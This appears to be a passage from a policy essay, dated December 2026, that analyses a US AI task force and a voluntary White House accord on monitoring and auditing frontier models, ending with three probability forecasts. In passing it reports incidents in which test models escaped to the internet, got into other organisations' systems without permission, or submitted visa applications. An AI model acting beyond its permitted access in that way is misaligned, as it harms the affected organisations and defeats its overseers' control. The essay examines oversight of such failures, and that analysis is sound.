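Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries are also members. Riley adds two advisers from outside government, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy until March. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), the group will also work with consumers, religious groups, operators of critical infrastructure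 and AI companies, but none of them is reported to have a seat.

The deadline depends on when the 120 days began. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the limit on the day of Trump's announcement, and counting from that day gives 1 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the 120 days began when the charter was adopted, which gives 12 February. The later date is safer for a forecast.

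The number of reports is also unclear. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the 120-day report would cover the technology's risks and opportunities and how government handles the disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations would follow on how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. At its first meeting, the task force then decided to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to Gold, the council will assess the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and "dual-use applications" (those with both civilian and military uses), and in "model control and accountability". This could be the promised report or only material for it. If the officials have to wait for the scientists before writing their own report, 120 days is very short, since the UN panel needed about two months for a brief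 on a single incident.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael's job is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force had shown why it wanted such a system before it first met. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The four leaders then warned all AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". They didn't say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

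A threat like that could undermine the reporting system. Companies will probably report serious incidents that others are likely to discover anyway. But they have less reason to volunteer a near miss that nobody outside has noticed, especially if they expect a public reprimand, and those reports are often the most useful for preventing the next accident.

Participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites through Bloomberg. That fits the charter's warning about overregulation, and it gives forecasters good reason to think the task force is unlikely to propose a licensing system or mandatory tests.

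### The September accord

The task force inherited its main project, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is counted under SpaceX in the December announcements. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

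Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the text to a run of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from a test. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. The accord asks every company that trains and deploys the most advanced models for four layers of control:

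- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, so the design must look familiar to him. Listed companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But a financial auditor checks the accounts against published standards that the company didn't write. The accord contains no such standards for AI, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop some.

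Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord's main weakness is that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor could truthfully report that all of a company's controls were working as intended even if the company had designed them to do very little.

The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

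### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force's leaders met the six companies. The White House published the result that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has committed to:

| What each company promised | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
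| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check. A board committee that meets in January would be reviewing compliance with rules that may be only days old. The early meetings can show that the committees exist, but they can show little about whether the controls work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

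Four of the five commitments use firm wording, but the fifth, the board review meeting, is only an aim. If companies treat flexible terms as loosely as some governments did in Linos and Pegram's study, the board review is the commitment most likely to go unmet.

### What binds the companies

None of these commitments is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may make sense over time. It sets no date for that and doesn't say who would decide. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the deadlines carry no penalties. The auditors report to the board committee, and the published wording doesn't mention showing their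 findings to the public or the government.

Under existing law, the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an audit it never had might face a case, and Ferguson would have a say in bringing it. The FTC can also demand documents under its own statute, which is a stronger right to information than any the task force is reported to have. But the accord doesn't provide for using either power to enforce it, so the FTC would have to choose to do so.

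The dates make the promises easier to check. Before 3 December, a company could say indefinitely that it was working on an audit, but on 1 January anyone can ask for the auditor's name. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement that Semafor also calls nonbinding. Both descriptions seem fair.

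### Power without independence

There is good reason to expect the task force to matter, because the people writing its recommendations run many of the agencies that would carry them out. A president created the group after a series of alarming incidents, and both conditions were associated with higher adoption rates among the national security commissions. Clayton has also promised recommendations that agencies can follow under their existing powers, so Congress couldn't block them by refusing to pass a bill.

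The administration can also influence AI companies in ways that don't appear in any charter. In September a request from the Office of the National Cyber Director was enough to interrupt the UK AI Security Institute's early access to American models. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, and Clayton now run the task force's working group on the accord. A company considering skipping its audit will remember that the same officials can cause it problems in other areas.

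The forecasting procedure, applied mechanically, gives a high figure of 71 per cent. This is the base rate for crisis commissions, counting partial adoption, and it stays the same because the five points added for a presidential founder cancel the five subtracted for a very wide mandate. But the figure would mean much less than it did for the commissions Tama studied, because the task force is closer to a cabinet committee than to those advisory panels. More importantly, officials seldom recommend that their own agencies do something they oppose. If the FBI's director, who opposed a new national security branch, had helped lead the Robb-Silberman Commission, the proposal might never have reached its report. A high adoption rate for the task force could therefore show only that its members recommended what they already planned to do.

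The task force's lack of independence is most serious when it examines the government's own conduct. The report is supposed to cover how government handles the disclosure of security breaches, and some of the agencies involved answer to members of the task force. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which also had officials as members, wrote much more gently about a federal programme than about Microsoft.

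Clayton has also already taken a position on the largest question, whether to slow down. After Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Clayton said no American should think it a good strategy, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The president who appointed him agrees, so the task force is unlikely to back an auditor whose findings meant holding a model back for six months. These officials have the leverage to enforce the accord, but they want American companies to move quickly.

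In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the arrangement. He thinks self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with government and others with a stake in the technology. The task force at least provides a place for that collaboration, though it would be a better one if someone outside the administration and the companies could see the audits.

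The lack of a statute matters less in the short run. A later administration removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, but this task force should report almost two years before Trump's term ends. The danger is greater for the incident reporting system and the annual audits, which would have to continue after the present officials leave. The president could also lose interest in them well before then. His administration reversed its September request about the British institute within weeks.

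The first reading is probably right about dates and documents. The task force can get companies to appoint people and hold meetings, because these cost little and the White House can easily tell which companies haven't complied. The second reading becomes more plausible once an audit finds a problem that is expensive to fix.

### Three forecasts

The probabilities are original estimates made on 5 December 2026. The first two concern deadlines, and the third concerns what companies do.

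| Forecast | Probability | Date | Resolution criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six companies hire an external auditor on time | 60% | 31 December 2026 | Company documents, a White House statement or news reports confirm by 28 February 2027 that each of the six had engaged an external auditor or evaluator by 31 December |
| A risk report becomes public | 68% | 31 March 2027 | The US government publishes, in full or in summary, a report on AI's risks by the task force or by the president's science advisers at its request |
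| An audit changes what a company does | 41% | 31 December 2027 | One of the six companies or its auditor states publicly that an auditor engaged to meet the accord found a specific fault, and that the company fixed it, or delayed or restricted a model because of it |

If each of the six companies had an independent 95 per cent chance of hiring an auditor in time, the chance that all six would do so would be 74 per cent (0.95⁶). But the same White House is pressing all of them, so their results will tend to be correlated, and 80 per cent seems more reasonable. If they all do, there is perhaps a 75 per cent chance that somebody confirms it for every company, which brings the forecast to 60 per cent. Some companies may satisfy the criterion without changing anything, by counting a contract they already had with an outside evaluator.

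The second forecast allows almost seven weeks after 12 February because government reports are often late. It combines an 80 per cent chance that a report is ready by the end of March with an 85 per cent chance that the government publishes at least a summary. The main risk to publication is that the intelligence chief leading the work may classify much of it. Either report counts, to avoid a dispute about which one the 120 days referred to.

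For the third forecast, there is about an 85 per cent chance that at least one auditor completes an assessment by the end of 2027. If one does, there is an 80 per cent chance that an assessment leads a company to correct something, because new controls on fast-changing systems are bound to have faults. The chance that the public then hears about the correction, with the auditor credited, is perhaps 60 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described weaknesses that government testers found in their safeguards, so they may do the same for a private auditor. Multiplying the three estimates gives 41 per cent.

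A better measure of behaviour would be how quickly companies tell the government about incidents, since the task force complained about late notification in October. Outsiders could score that forecast only if Michael's reporting system published at least the number of reports and the average delay.

One slow company can make the first forecast fail, but the third requires only one company that is willing to talk, so a missed deadline at Nvidia or SpaceX should lower the third forecast's probability only slightly. If Anthropic and OpenAI both failed to name an auditor by the end of February, that probability should fall to about 25 per cent.
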